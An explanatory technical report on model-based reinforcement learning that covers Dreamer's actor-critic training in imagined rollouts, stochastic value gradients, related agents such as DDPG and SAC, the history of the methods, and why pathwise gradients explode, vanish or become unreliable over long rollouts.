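# Actors trained in imagination through learned world models and critics

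## Learning to act inside a learned model of the world

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The simplest agents learn only from what happens when they act. Others also learn a model of their environment that predicts the results of each action, and they use these predictions to work out how to behave. They can need much less real experience, which matters when experience is slow to collect or wears out a robot. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. The network that picks Dreamer's actions trains entirely on sequences predicted by a learned model.

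Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a common small example of such a task. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used a physical 0.7 kg cart on a track, with a freely swinging pole attached. The state describes the situation at one moment, here with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a horizontal push on the cart of up to 10 newtons in either direction. The reward is a number given at every time step; suppose it is 1 while the pole stands upright and 0 otherwise.

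One reward is a poor measure of one push, since a push that keeps the pole up now may send the cart toward the end of the track. Agents therefore aim at the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a pole that never falls earns a return of 100, and a pole that falls after 50 steps and stays down earns about 39.5. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case, is the effective horizon: roughly the number of future steps that matter.

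The agent has three learned parts. The actor, or policy, is a network that maps a state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The critic, or value function, estimates the discounted return that the current actor will collect from a given state onward. The world model predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action.

With an actor and a world model, the agent can practice without using the real cart. The actor chooses a push based on the current state, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence of computed states, pushes and rewards is called an imagined rollout. The imagined return is the discounted reward that the model predicts the actor will collect, and the realized return is what the same actor collects on the real cart. Because a rollout has to end, the agent usually adds the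 critic's estimate for the last state to the predicted rewards before it. Using this estimate in place of the rewards beyond the end of the rollout is called bootstrapping.

Gradient ascent improves a network by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers its behavior depends on. The gradient of the return gives, for each parameter, how fast the return would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient ascent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that raises the return, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in neural networks, applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back through each layer.

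### The training loop

Dreamer receives camera images instead of the four numbers that describe the cart-pole, so its world model includes an encoder that compresses the images and actions so far into a vector called the latent state. The model predicts each latent state from the previous one without generating the images in between. This takes so little computation that thousands of rollouts can run in parallel. The agent then repeats the following loop.

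1. It acts. The first few episodes consist of random actions; later the actor chooses, with some noise added so that the agent tries new things.
2. It stores the images, actions and rewards in a dataset that keeps growing.
3. It draws a batch of stored sequences and adjusts the world model to predict them better.
4. From every state in those sequences, it generates an imagined rollout of fixed length using the current actor.
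5. It updates the critic and the actor on these rollouts, returns to step 3 for a set number of rounds, and then acts again.

Imagined rollouts start from situations the agent has actually encountered, and the model generates only what follows. For each state along a rollout, Dreamer computes a lambda-return, a weighted average of estimates that each use predicted rewards up to a different depth and the critic's estimate beyond it. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its output and the lambda-return, and adjusts the actor to increase the lambda-return. The two depend on each other, because the lambda-return includes the critic's estimates and a change in the actor changes the returns that the critic has to predict.

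While the actor learns, its gradient passes through the world model, but the update changes only the actor's parameters. If the update also changed the model, it could easily raise the predicted reward by making the model's predictions more optimistic. The model learns only from recorded experience, where overly optimistic predictions count as errors.

A fixed model can still be wrong, and the loop relies on fresh data to correct it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) presents a result about when this works. The result treats the loop as a game in which one player picks the policy with the highest return in the model, and the other picks the model with the lowest prediction error on the states and actions that this policy produces in the real environment. If they reach an equilibrium, where the model is accurate on the policy's own behavior and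 the policy cannot be improved inside the model, then the policy's real return falls short of the best possible by a bounded amount. However, the bound depends on how much the states an optimal policy would visit in the environment differ from those it would visit in the model. A model can be accurate on the states the current actor visits but badly wrong about those a better actor would visit, and more data from the current actor will not reveal the error.

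### Three uses for a model

Training an actor on imagined rollouts is one of several ways to use a world model, and the alternatives are easy to confuse because they can share the same model. The oldest alternative in reinforcement learning uses the model to generate extra training data. Sutton described this scheme, called Dyna, in the 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In each pass through the inner loop, the program picks a state, chooses an action, and gets the next state and reward, sometimes from the world and sometimes from the model. It moves its value estimate for the state toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then strengthens or weakens the tendency to take that action according to how far off the estimate was. The same update applies to real and hypothetical experience.

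Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With no model steps, each trip through the maze taught the system about one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100 model steps for each real one, the system generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Ten model steps gave a smaller but still large gain.

He also changed the 54-square maze partway through. When a wall closed the short path and a longer one opened, one version of Dyna almost stopped collecting rewards, while two others found the detour after about 800 steps. In another test, a shortcut opened and the old route stayed clear. Only the version that added a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The other systems' models still had a wall there, and they had no occasion to correct this while they followed the known route,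 which is the same gap as in Murphy's bound.

A planner uses the model each time it chooses an action. In model predictive control, a common form, the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return over the next several steps, executes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and searches again. A simple search tries many random sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method refines this by fitting a probability distribution to the best sequences, sampling new ones from it, and repeating. This report calls any such procedure a decision-time planner.

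Searching at every step is slow, and Murphy presents an amortized policy as the remedy. The agent optimizes beforehand and stores the result in a network that gives an action in one pass. Dyna also acts without searching at each step. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action. Dyna's policy learns from both real and imagined experience, whereas Dreamer's actor and critic learn only from imagined rollouts.

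Besides speed, planners and policies differ in how they handle later observations. A planner that commits to a whole action sequence in each search doesn't account for what it will observe along the way. Murphy gives a small example in which the best fixed sequence earns 20, while an agent that goes up first and then chooses according to where it lands always earns 30. A policy can represent the second strategy directly because it maps states to actions. Replanning at every step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each new search still ignores later observations.

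Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with PlaNet, a planner that searches in a learned world model of the same kind. Across 20 control tasks, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 and PlaNet 332 after 5 million environment steps. D4PG, the strongest agent without a model, reached 786 after 100 million steps. Unlike PlaNet, Dreamer has both a trained policy and a critic that accounts for rewards beyond the end of the rollout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training a policy.

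The remaining use of a model is to supply derivatives. Pushing a real cart yields a reward, but doesn't show how that reward would have changed if the push had been slightly harder. A world model built from neural networks can show this, because a computer can differentiate every step from push to state to reward. Applying the chain rule back to the actor's parameters then gives a pathwise gradient. Dyna works without derivatives, as in Sutton's maze, where the model was a table. The first Dreamer trains its policy in the background, as Dyna does, but gets the policy's gradient by differentiating the model.

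### Where the idea came from

The ingredients are much older than Dreamer. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos (1998) dates his first adaptive-critic design, a controller trained using a learned evaluation, to a 1971 PhD proposal. He dates his first presentation of backpropagation through time, which computes exact derivatives across many steps of a process, to 1974. Dreamer combines the two as Werbos describes, using derivatives for the next n steps and a critic to estimate the costs or payoffs beyond them.

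In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow trained a neural network, the controller, to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock without moving forward. The only error signal was the trailer's final position and angle, available only after many steering decisions. They first trained a small network, the emulator, to predict the truck's next position from its current position and the steering signal. They then let the controller back the truck up, measured the final error, and backpropagated it through alternating copies of the emulator and controller, one pair for each step. Each pair had four layers, so a long maneuver became a very deep network. After about 20,000 attempts, in 16 lessons of increasing difficulty, the typical error was about 3 percent of a truck length sideways and 7 degrees in the trailer's angle.

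Nguyen and Widrow took the final error from the truck simulation itself and used the emulator only for derivatives, whereas Dreamer's learned model supplies both the derivatives and the score. A faulty emulator could therefore adjust the controller in the wrong direction, but it could not give a bad parking job a good score.

Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) describe the method in general terms in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*. Ordinary supervised learning needs a teacher who supplies the right output. In control, the teacher can usually specify only the desired outcome, and an unknown system determines how the learner's actions affect that outcome. A learned internal model of that system connects the actions to the outcome. In the subtitle of their longer article, *Forward Models* (1992), they call this learning with a "distal teacher".

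Brody (1991), in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, traced the slow learning of a related architecture by Jordan and Robert Jacobs to differentiation through a model with redundant inputs. When two inputs always move together in the data, a network can predict the outcome correctly no matter how it divides the effect between them, so its derivative with respect to either input is unreliable. Brody's correction cut the learning time on cart-pole balancing by a factor of about 50 to 100.

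In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* came closest to the later agents. A recurrent controller network learned from gradients passed through a recurrent model network. The model predicted the controller's future inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" units that carried the reward. In one version, the model learned first from random interactions and was then frozen while the controller learned. In the other, both learned at once. Schmidhuber also described adding a critic that predicted the discounted sum of future pain. With such a critic, all five pole-balancing runs reached a trial of over 30,000 steps within 750 failures. An earlier system had needed more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps.

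The same paper describes three problems. The model may be wrong, which makes the controller's gradient wrong too. The model may forget what it learned about old situations as the controller moves into new ones. The controller may also settle on an action that looks best under an imperfect model and repeat it, so the model never learns what the alternatives would have done. Schmidhuber calls this deadlock, and it can happen even when the model perfectly predicts the result of every action the controller takes. His partial remedy was to make the controller's outputs random to an adjustable degree.

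Two decades later, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's program PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from only 17.5 seconds of interaction. It had no critic and instead computed the gradient of the predicted cost over a whole trial. It used this gradient to optimize the policy until the policy stopped improving, ran one trial on the pendulum, refitted the model to all the data, and repeated the process. Deisenroth and Rasmussen attributed the efficiency to how PILCO handled uncertainty. Many functions fit a small set of observations, and a model that settles on one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence. PILCO used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, and carried those margins forward through the entire trajectory.

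Neural world models and critics extend this method to camera images and long tasks, but they also give the actor more learned quantities whose errors it can exploit. Gradient ascent favors any push that raises the imagined return, even one that does so only because of an error in the model or critic and would not work on the cart. How often do actors learn to exploit such errors, and how does this happen? Would a decision-time planner, which searches the same model afresh from each real state, exploit the same errors?

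## How the actor's gradient passes through the model and the critic

Errors in the model and the critic reach the actor through the gradient that trains it, and a case small enough to work by hand shows what goes into that gradient. Let the state be a single number s that starts at s₀ = 0. The actor applies the same push θ in every state, so θ is its only parameter. The learned model predicts that a push a takes the state s to

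s′ = 0.9s + 0.5a

The predicted reward at s₁ is −(s₁ − 1)², which peaks at s₁ = 1. The rollout ends at s₂, where the critic estimates that everything still to come is worth 2s₂. With γ = 0.9, the imagined return counted from s₁ is

J(θ) = −(s₁ − 1)² + 0.9 × 2s₂

At θ = 1, the model predicts s₁ = 0.5 and then s₂ = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95. The reward's slope at s₁ is −2(0.5 − 1) = 1. Each unit of θ moves s₁ by 0.5, so the reward adds 0.5 to the gradient. The critic's slope is 2, or 1.8 after discounting. Each unit of θ moves s₂ by 0.95, of which 0.5 comes from the second push and 0.45 from the first push, carried forward through the model. The critic therefore adds 1.8 × 0.95 = 1.71, which is 77% of the total gradient of 2.21.

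This calculation uses only slopes. If the critic overestimated every state by 100, the imagined return would rise by 90 and the gradient would stay at 2.21. If the critic's slope were 3 instead of 2, its estimate for s₂ would change by less than 1, but its contribution to the gradient would grow from 1.71 to about 2.57. With the original model and critic held fixed, gradient ascent would increase θ to 5.42, past the value of 2 that maximizes the reward at s₁.

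### The backward recursion

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, write this calculation for any differentiable actor, model and reward. Let π be the actor, f the model, r the reward, and V the return from a state onward, with primes for the next time step. For an actor and a model without randomness, the chain rule gives two equations:

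∂V/∂s = ∂r/∂s + ∂r/∂a · ∂π/∂s + γ · ∂V′/∂s′ · (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s)

∂V/∂θ = ∂r/∂a · ∂π/∂θ + γ · ∂V′/∂s′ · ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂θ + γ · ∂V′/∂θ

The first equation gives the slope of the return with respect to the state. A small change in the state alters the reward both directly and through the action. The changes in state and action also alter the next state. The program has already computed the return's slope with respect to that next state, because it works backward from the end of the trajectory. The second equation gives the slope with respect to the actor's parameters. They affect the current action, and through it both the reward and the next state. The last term accounts for their effect on all later actions.

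In the example, the recursion starts at s₂ with the critic's slope of 2. At s₁, the reward contributes 1 and the critic contributes 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.62, for a slope of 2.62. The terms with ∂π/∂s are zero because this actor ignores the state. The first push contributes 2.62 × 0.5 = 1.31 and the second contributes 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.90, so the sum is again 2.21. Each further step back multiplies the slope by the model's derivatives, so the gradient can explode or vanish over long rollouts.

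### Differentiating through random choices

Actors and world models usually contain random steps, and these interrupt the chain rule. If a program simply draws a push from a bell curve, nothing in the result tells it how the push would have changed under slightly different parameters. Reparameterization removes the difficulty by drawing the noise first, from a fixed distribution, and then computing the push from it:

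a = μ(s) + σ(s) · ε

The network outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and ε comes from a standard normal distribution, which does not depend on the network's parameters. Once the program has drawn ε, the action is μ + σε, an ordinary function of the network's outputs. Raising μ by 0.1 raises the action by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 raises it by 0.1ε.

Suppose the first push in the example is θ + σε, with θ = 1 and σ = 1, and only the reward at s₁ counts. A draw of ε = 1 gives a push of 2 and s₁ = 1, where the reward is flat, so the gradient for θ is 0. A draw of ε = −1 gives a push of 0 and s₁ = 0, where the gradient for θ is 1. The average is 0.5, the same as without noise. For σ, the same two samples give gradients of 0 and −1, which average −0.5. The reward curves downward, so noise lowers the average reward, and gradient ascent will reduce σ.

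The averaging is legitimate because the distribution of ε doesn't depend on the parameters. The gradient of an average over ε is therefore the average of the gradients. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set this pathwise estimator beside the likelihood-ratio estimator, also known as REINFORCE. For a random quantity x with density p and a payoff g(x), the two are

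pathwise: the average of g′(x) · ∂x/∂θ

likelihood ratio: the average of g(x) · ∂log p(x)/∂θ

The pathwise form requires the payoff's slope, while the other form requires only its value. Weber and colleagues note that reparameterization is always possible, but the result isn't always differentiable. A choice between two buttons, for example, jumps as the parameters change and has no useful slope. The pathwise form works much better with continuous actions, such as pushes and torques.

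### Stochastic value gradients

Earlier methods of this kind could train only deterministic policies. Heess and colleagues reparameterized both the actor and the model, which let them apply the backward recursion to stochastic policies in stochastic environments. They called the resulting methods stochastic value gradients (SVG) and numbered each one by how many model steps the gradient crosses before reaching a learned value function.

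SVG(∞) has no critic. The agent acts for a whole episode, refits the model to all its stored data, and runs the recursion from the last step of the episode to the first. It then updates the policy once and doesn't reuse that episode for later policy updates.

SVG(1) takes one step through the model and then uses the slope of a critic V(s). For one recorded transition, the gradient is

w · (∂r/∂a + γ · ∂V/∂s′ · ∂f/∂a) · ∂π/∂θ

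The weight w lets the agent reuse old transitions. It is the probability density the current policy assigns to the recorded action, divided by the density under the policy that chose it. Actions the current policy would rarely take therefore receive little weight.

SVG(0) has no model, and its critic is a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The actor's gradient reduces to ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂θ.

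All three use states that the agent actually visited. The alternative is to let the actor and the model generate a trajectory and to differentiate along that. Heess and colleagues avoided this because prediction errors accumulate, so after many steps the model may be computing derivatives at states the real system would never reach. On a real trajectory the states are correct by construction, and the model supplies only the derivatives. Nguyen and Widrow used their truck emulator in the same way.

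A real trajectory doesn't include the noise values that the recursion requires, so SVG infers them. Given a recorded state, action and next state, it finds the noise that would have made the actor choose that action and the model produce that next state. With additive noise, the model's noise is the real next state minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts a pole angle of 4 degrees and the real angle is 5, the inferred noise is 1 degree. Adding it moves the model's output to 5 degrees, where the program evaluates the next derivative. This works equally well whether the difference came from a random gust or a mistake in the model. However, it doesn't correct errors in the model's derivatives, which can still compound as the gradient passes backward through the steps.

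Heess and colleagues tested the choice on a task with a simulated hand that pulls a ball by a spring, while gravity and random forces act on the ball. The hand had to bring both to a target, and the only reward came at the last of 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned this easily. An otherwise identical method that differentiated along the model's own trajectories made little progress. (Heess and colleagues call that method a planner, but it trains a policy on imagined rollouts and does no search while acting.)

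In a second experiment, Heess and colleagues trained a three-link swimmer while shrinking the part of the model devoted to each state variable from 20 hidden units to 10 and then 5. SVG(∞) got much worse, while SVG(1) performed as well as before. Both methods took their states from real episodes, so SVG(∞) presumably got worse because it multiplied faulty model derivatives over many steps. SVG(1) uses the model's derivatives only once and relies on the critic for the rest.

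The critic can also be the weak part. When Heess and colleagues cut the first layer of the value network from 200 units to 100 and then 50 on a cart-pole task, SVG(1) lost less performance than a method that relied on a Q-function alone. They suggest that the dynamics model holds some of the information that the Q-function would otherwise have to learn.

### Dreamer's update

Dreamer goes back to differentiating along imagined trajectories, but keeps them short and ends each with a critic's value estimate. This loses the protection of real states, but the actor can practice its current behavior from any stored state, without importance weights to correct for an older policy's choices. In the published settings, Hafner and colleagues draw 50 stored sequences of 50 steps and start a 15-step rollout from every state in them. Each update therefore uses 2,500 rollouts and 37,500 imagined steps.

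The transition model, the part of the world model that predicts the next latent state, outputs the means and standard deviations of 30 normally distributed numbers. Dreamer samples these numbers by reparameterization, so gradients can pass from each latent state to the one before.

Dreamer samples actions in the same way, with one addition:

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) · ε)

Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the action within a motor's limits. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and ε = 1, the action is tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. On the cart with its limit of 10 newtons, that is a push of 6.6 newtons. The slope of tanh is 1 − a², which is about 0.56 here but only 0.02 at an action of 0.99, so an actor that already pushes nearly as hard as it can receives very little gradient through that action. For tasks with discrete actions, Dreamer samples a choice in the forward pass. In the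 backward pass, it passes the gradient to the probabilities as if it had not sampled, an approximation called the straight-through estimator.

The actor's target is the lambda-return. Let G(k) be the estimate that uses k predicted rewards and then the critic v:

G(k) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

For a rollout of H steps, the lambda-return of the first state is

(1 − λ) · [G(1) + λG(2) + … + λᴴ⁻²G(H−1)] + λᴴ⁻¹G(H)

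The weights add up to 1. Setting λ = 0 keeps only the one-step estimate, which leans almost entirely on the critic, and λ = 1 keeps only the longest, which leans most on the model. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and H = 15, so G(1) gets 5% of the weight and G(15) gets about 49%. For later states in the rollout, the estimates stop at the same final state and contain fewer rewards. A program can compute all of them in one backward pass, since each lambda-return equals

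current reward + γ · [(1 − λ) · critic at the next state + λ · lambda-return of the next state]

When γ is 0.99, most of the return comes from the critic even with 15 steps. Suppose a pole stays upright forever, with a reward of 1 per step. An accurate critic outputs 100 in every state, and the lambda-return of the first state is also 100. About 10 of that comes from the predicted rewards and the other 90 from the critic. The gradient can be divided quite differently between the two, because their shares of it depend on slopes, as in the example with θ.

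The actor's update increases the sum of the lambda-returns over all imagined states, and the critic's update reduces

½ · (v(s) − lambda-return of s)²

summed over the same states. The actor's gradient flows through the critic, the reward model, the transition model and the sampled actions, but changes only the actor. In the critic's update, Dreamer treats the lambda-return as a constant, an operation known as stopping the gradient. Otherwise the critic could reduce its error by moving the target toward its own prediction.

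In tasks that can end early, the world model also predicts at each step whether the episode continues, and Dreamer gives less weight to imagined steps that the episode would probably end before reaching. Dreamer also scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 100.

Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor on the predicted rewards alone, without a critic. This actor was shortsighted. It managed tasks such as walking, in which good behavior is rewarded within a few steps, but failed at tasks with delayed rewards, such as swinging up a two-link pendulum. The full agent, with its critic, also depended much less on the rollout length.

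### Agents that differentiate only a Q-function

Several widely used agents train their actors with pathwise gradients and have no world model at all. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one of them, DDPG. Its actor μ is deterministic, and its gradient is the average over recorded states of

∂Q/∂a · ∂μ/∂θ

The update computes how the Q-function's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor accordingly. No gradient passes from one time step to another, so an action's consequences affect the update only to the extent that the Q-function has already learned them.

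Dreamer's critic takes only the state as input. Such a critic couldn't train the actor in DDPG, because v(s) has no slope with respect to the action, but in Dreamer the transition model links the action to the next state. In the example with θ, an accurate Q-function at s₀ would give the first push's 1.31 as a single slope, without separating the 0.5 due to a reward from the 0.81 due to later value. The critic would then supply all of the push instead of 77%.

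For each recorded transition, DDPG trains its critic to move Q(s, a) toward the observed reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and the action the actor would take there. Because the critic helps produce its own targets, learning tends to diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues computed the targets with copies of the actor and critic that slowly follow the trained networks, and found these copies crucial. Hafner and colleagues did not find such copies necessary in the first Dreamer.

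Soft actor-critic, or SAC, adds randomness and a reason to keep it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of how spread out its action choices are. At each recorded state, the actor maximizes the average of

Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s)

where α sets the price of predictability. SAC reparameterizes its actions with the same tanh formula that Dreamer later adopted. Amos, Stanton and colleagues (2020), in *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning*, show that its actor update is equivalent to SVG(0) with an entropy term added.

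The entropy term matters because a pathwise gradient also trains the amount of noise. *OffCon³* (Ball and Roberts, 2021) shows that adding noise of variance σ² to the actor's action changes the expected value by approximately σ²/2 times the second derivative of Q with respect to the action. Near the best action that derivative is negative, so noise lowers the expected value and the gradient reduces σ, just as it did for the reward at s₁. In the paper's deterministic simulations, the noise in SVG(0) quickly fell to almost zero, which made the agent effectively DDPG. The first Dreamer has no entropy term either, but it adds separate noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to the actions it takes in the environment.

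### Rollout length and the critic's training data

Methods between SVG(0) and Dreamer differ in how far the actor's gradient passes through the model and in whether the critic learns from real or imagined experience. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) describes a version of SVG(1) that differs only in ending with a Q-function instead of a state-value function, so that comparing it with SVG(0) isolates the effect of the single step through the model.

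*Model Embedding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2020) also takes one step, but uses the model's prediction of the next state where SVG(1) would use the recorded one. The current policy chooses the action, so the weight w is not needed, and the agent can update the policy several times from the same stored states. In the paper's tests, this performed much better than restricting the policy gradient to real transitions. The method still trains the critic on real transitions, to keep the model's errors out of it.

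*Imagined Value Gradients* (Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced IVG, the closest relative of Dreamer, at about the same time as Dreamer. IVG controls a simulated robot arm from two cameras and the arm's own sensors. It predicts a latent state of 128 numbers with a deterministic transition, and imagines five steps by default. IVG computes a separate gradient for each depth from one to five and averages them equally, whereas Dreamer's lambda-return gives more weight to the deepest estimate. IVG's critic learns from recorded rewards.

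Amos and colleagues extended SAC in the same direction. Their agent, SAC-SVG(H), unrolls a deterministic model for H steps, sums the predicted rewards and entropy terms, and uses SAC's ordinary Q-function to estimate the value at the end of the rollout. The critic trains only on real data. With H = 0, the method reduces to SAC.

| Method | Model steps in the actor's gradient | States along the way | Critic at the end | Critic's training data |
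|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, SAC, SVG(0) | 0 | real | Q(s, a) | real |
| SVG(1) | 1 | real | V(s) | real |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 | imagined after the first | V(s) | real |
| SAC-SVG(H) | H, often 2 | imagined after the first | Q(s, a) | real |
| IVG | 1 to 5, equal weights | imagined after the first | V(s) | real |
| Dreamer (2019) | up to 15, lambda weights | imagined after the first | V(s) | imagined |
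| SVG(∞) | whole episode | real | none | none |

Passing the actor's gradient through a few model steps helps a great deal, but passing it through more can hurt. Amos and colleagues trained simulated walking bodies for 200,000 steps and averaged the final reward over ten runs. A four-legged "ant" scored 511 with plain SAC, 3,691 with one model step and 4,473 with two, but only 1,389 with ten. A one-legged hopper scored 2,180 with SAC, 2,852 with two model steps and −2,511 with ten. The best number of model steps ranged from two for the ant and hopper to four for a two-legged walker.

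IVG worked with longer rollouts. When Byravan and colleagues trained it to stack one block on another, it learned stably with rollouts of 0, 1, 5 and 20 steps, and going from 0 to 5 steps made learning faster. Averaging over depths was essential for the longest rollouts, because learning failed completely with only the 20-step gradient. The team suggests that model errors had built up along the rollout.

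Dreamer's 15 steps fit this pattern only in part. Like IVG, it averages estimates over depths, but it gives the deepest one 49% of the weight, while the 20-step IVG gives each depth 5%. Dreamer's model, observations and critic also differ from those of SAC-SVG(H), so these experiments do not explain why Dreamer works at 15 steps and SAC-SVG(H) breaks down at ten.

Amos and colleagues tried using the model to compute the critic's targets as well as the actor's gradient. The agent performed as well at first, but its performance on the harder tasks gradually declined. They think the likely cause is that recent transitions made up an ever smaller part of the dataset, so the model became less accurate on the agent's current behavior. Dreamer trains its critic entirely in imagination, so the critic estimates the rewards the actor would collect in the model. An error in the model can then enter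 the actor's gradient twice, through the rollout and through the slope of a critic that learned from such rollouts.

Researchers still use this form of update. In *SuperMimic* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to follow recorded motions, the policy gradient runs back through 32 imagined steps while the world model's parameters stay fixed. A critic estimates the return beyond those steps, so the model has to be accurate only over those 32. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) applies the same structure to bodies moving in a simulated fluid, with rollouts of 16 steps, or 32 for an eel. Here the world model is fixed only during policy updates. After every 64 new simulator transitions, the agent updates the model, then the policy, then the critic.

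## Why gradients degrade over long imagined rollouts

The backward recursion multiplies the gradient by one factor for each step between an action and a later reward. When the state is a vector, each factor is a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the full gradient for a racing drone in *DiffDreamer*. The gradient of a reward at step t is a sum with a term for every earlier action, and each term contains the Jacobians of all the steps from that action to t.

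Such a product depends heavily on whether its factors are above or below one. Over 15 steps, a factor of 1.2 multiplies the gradient by about 15, and a factor of 0.8 multiplies it by about 0.035. Over 50 steps, the multipliers are about 9,100 and 0.000014. An exploding gradient makes updates large and erratic, while a vanishing one carries almost no information about delayed effects. Discounting does little to prevent explosion, since 15 steps at γ = 0.99 shrink the gradient by only 14%. With a vector state, both problems can occur at once. If one component of the gradient grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and another shrinks by a factor of 0.8, the first outweighs the second by more than 400 to 1 after 15 steps.

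The actor's own reactions are part of each factor. Suppose a pole's lean s changes according to

s′ = 1.2s + 0.5a

so that it grows by 20% per step if nothing pushes back. An actor that always pushes a = −0.8s turns this into s′ = 0.8s. The same model can therefore produce exploding gradients under one actor and vanishing ones under another, and training keeps changing the actor. Some programs block the gradient at the actor's input, which removes these reactions from the product and leaves the factor at 1.2. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, do this and found that it made no difference to performance in their tests.

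### When the direction becomes random

If a gradient is too large but points in a useful direction, the program can simply scale it down, as Dreamer does. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found a case where the direction was useless too. They kept PILCO's learned model of the cart-pole but replaced its analytic predictions with randomly sampled trajectories, and differentiated along those. Each trajectory lasted three seconds, or 30 steps, with no critic to estimate the value of the later steps and so allow a shorter rollout.

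Parmas and colleagues then moved the policy's parameters along a straight line, computing the gradient at each point from 1,000 trajectories with the same random numbers. The pathwise gradient's variance was low at first, but further along the line it jumped to about 400,000 times its starting value, so an accurate estimate there would have needed roughly 400 million trajectories. They compare following such a gradient to a random walk.

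With the random numbers fixed, the pathwise gradient was the exact slope of the average cost over those 1,000 trajectories. But the system was chaotic, so small changes early in a trajectory led to very different endings, which added tiny, steep wiggles to the average cost curve. The curve underneath was smooth, and comparing costs at well-separated parameter values and using the likelihood-ratio estimator gave matching estimates of its slope. The wiggles aren't tall, so they barely affect methods that don't differentiate the cost.

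In learning tests with 300 trajectories per update and 100 repeats, the pathwise gradient solved the cart-pole task in 74% of runs at a moderate noise level, compared with 96% for the likelihood-ratio estimator. On a simulated unicycle, the pathwise gradient succeeded in 80% of runs and the likelihood-ratio estimator in 47%. A combination of the two succeeded in 99% of runs on cart-pole and 94% on the unicycle. At each step of the backward pass, it averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance, so it can still use pathwise derivatives over short stretches.

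### Contacts, jumps and stiff springs

The cart-pole model was learned, so that result doesn't show whether a better model would fix the problem. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) tested physics simulators that supply exact derivatives and found several ways pathwise gradients can still fail.

The simplest case involves a jump in the reward. Suppose a throw earns 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. If the throws vary a little, aiming higher raises the average reward. Yet for almost any single throw, aiming slightly higher doesn't change the reward, so every sampled gradient is 0. Taking more samples doesn't help, and the error can't be detected from their variance, which is also 0.

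Ordinary neural networks are continuous, so a learned model can't contain a true jump, but it can learn a very steep ramp. The pathwise gradient is then correct on average, but nearly all of that average comes from a few rare samples. In an example from Suh and colleagues, the slope is 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise. For β = 0.001, the average slope is 1, but a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias.

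Stiffness degrades pathwise gradients even without hidden samples. In one task, a block had to push another block to a target over 200 steps, with the contact simulated as a spring. Pathwise gradients worked better than REINFORCE with a spring constant of 10, but worse with 1,000. On a double pendulum, which is a chaotic system, the variance of the pathwise gradient overtook that of REINFORCE as the horizon grew. The bound Suh and colleagues derive for REINFORCE's variance grows with the number of steps, but doesn't depend on how steep the dynamics are.

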